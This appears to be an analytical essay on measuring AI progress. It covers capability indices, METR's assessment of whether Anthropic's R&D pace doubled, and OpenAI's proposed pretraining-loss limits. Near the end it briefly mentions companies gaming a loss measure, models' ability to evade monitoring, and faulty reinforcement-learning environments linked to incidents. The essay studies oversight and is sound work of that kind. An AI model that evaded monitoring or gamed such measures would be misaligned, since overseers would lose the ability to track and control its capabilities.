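To tell whether progress has doubled, one needs a scale on which last year's gain and this year's can be compared. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rests on a simple model of how scores arise:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results together. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

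If C equals D, the model should score 50%. With an a of 0.1, it should score 73% if C is 10 points above D, 88% if C is 20 points above, and 95% if C is 30 points above. Each 10-point gain in C raises the score by less than the one before, so the index needs harder tests as models improve.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every C and every D changes none of the predicted scores. Doubling every C and D while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving two models fixed scores.

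Lund and colleagues quote a 26% rise since GPT-4. The table shows how that figure would change with other anchors. The middle row uses Epoch AI's own anchor.

| Anchors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Best models of 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 50 | 26 | 59 | 127% |
| 130 and 150 | 126 | 159 | 26% |
| 1,030 and 1,050 | 1,026 | 1,059 | 3% |

A threshold of "25% above GPT-4" would be meaningless without stated anchors. But the rise since GPT-4 is the same multiple of the gap between the anchors in every row. A doubled rate is also a ratio of gaps, so "from 10 points a year to 20" has a fixed meaning on this index. That meaning still depends on the formula's assumption that a point represents as much progress near the top of the scale as near the bottom.

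### Had Anthropic doubled its pace?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives the main estimates of how fast progress has been since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024:

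| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The threshold of 2 is inside all three ranges, so the evidence can't settle whether Anthropic is above or below it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who could see only public releases would have found it easier to conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

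When an estimate is this close to a threshold, small differences in wording sound like differences in classification. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

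Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued on November 6 that it already had. The company determined in the November 10 filing that it had met the threshold, though its models may not have changed in those few days.

The definition requires the earlier rate to double and AI to be a large part of the reason. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. An 80% share comfortably satisfies the third condition but makes the first harder to meet. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, and AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, then the rate without AI would have been 1.2. The actual rate is 1.67 times that,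 and a strict reading of the policy would require double, or 2.4. This calculation assumes that the contributions simply add together, which they may not. Under the policy, Anthropic can also count a doubling it only expects.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong after METR's assessment came out, raises a more basic objection to the baseline. It points out that the best scores on the Epoch index had already started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, so Anthropic may have had the same speedup later, with AI assistance having little to do with it.

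This fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when all developers are included, since an industry-wide baseline already contains OpenAI's earlier jump. METR offers two other possible explanations for that figure, that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but argues that AI now sustains the faster pace. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors.

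So outsiders can check the 1.9 figure to some extent, but they can't check the judgement about its cause, which matters equally to the threshold. I would put more weight on METR's conclusion than on the public curve alone, because its staff saw the hidden evidence and had reason to be critical. But a regulator that adopted a similar threshold would need the right to see that evidence too. It would also have to monitor capability separately, because a threshold based on pace would apply to a new company whose weak models improve at double the old rate, but not to the leader, whose far more capable models improve at the old rate.

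### Limits on pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on a different scale, pretraining loss, and suggested that all the leading developers adopt limits based on it. According to Kaplan's summary, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

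Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If it gives probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces.

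Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms. A better-designed model can predict text more accurately, and so have a lower loss, even if its training used less compute. This matters now that Kaplan has disclosed how little compute some leading models used. Loss can also be measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss leaves out everything the second stage adds. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

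| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone tracking only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

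Companies could also game the measure. They normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, and Kaplan thinks they could change their training or the test format to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Even without gaming, differences in method can change the reported loss. Suppose two models predict the same 1,200-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 600, but one splits the text into 300 pieces and the other into 240. Their losses per piece are 2.0 and 2.5. Dividing by characters instead removes this difference, but each company still uses its own code and test data. According to oaoage, Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable between companies, so a common limit couldn't yet be a single number.

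Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies that can't go further in pretraining will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore make the finished models riskier at the same level of ability.

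Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring that speedup raises all the difficulties of METR's assessment again. Loss is at least easy to calculate, and what it misses is well understood, so it seems worth reporting even if it is a poor limit on its own.

The most useful part of Pachocki's proposal may be its rule for moving the limit, which could also be used with a score other than loss. The limit would move only when developers had become better at understanding and monitoring what they build, unlike a threshold tied to the largest training run or to rival models.
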